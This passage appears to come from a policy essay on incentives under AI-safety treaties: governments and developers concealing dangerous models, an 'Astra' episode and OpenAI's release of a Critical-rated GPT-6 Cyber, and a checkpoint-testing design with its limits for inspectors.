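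The sums also depend on the developer wanting to sell the model. A government that wants it for its armed forces loses little when a plan bars public release. Supporters answer that without a plan such a government would keep the model in secret, and that supervising the model is better than not knowing about it. This argument has some force for an undecided government, but one that trained the model as a weapon would not admit to it under either rule.

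Astra is weak evidence for either side. OpenAI announced its doubts within a day of reaching its conclusion, as supporters would predict of a company that expected to keep its model. But a treaty-style admission would have had much worse consequences for the company, and customers can read a "Critical" rating as a sign of how capable a product is. In early November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had also rated Critical, to selected security customers and planned to widen access within weeks. The record does not include companies that found a problem and kept quiet.

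A better design would return an honest developer to where it would have been without the accident. If a treaty required a test at each training checkpoint, a developer that found its model over the limit could delete it and go back to the last checkpoint that had passed. It would lose the training since then but keep a model worth about 50, the same as its careful competitor's, and the other parties would have little reason to object. Inspectors could check whether it had run the tests on time, which would help to separate accidents from gambles. They still could not prove that the developer had deleted the later version, and because tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, the checkpoint that passed might already have the forbidden one.
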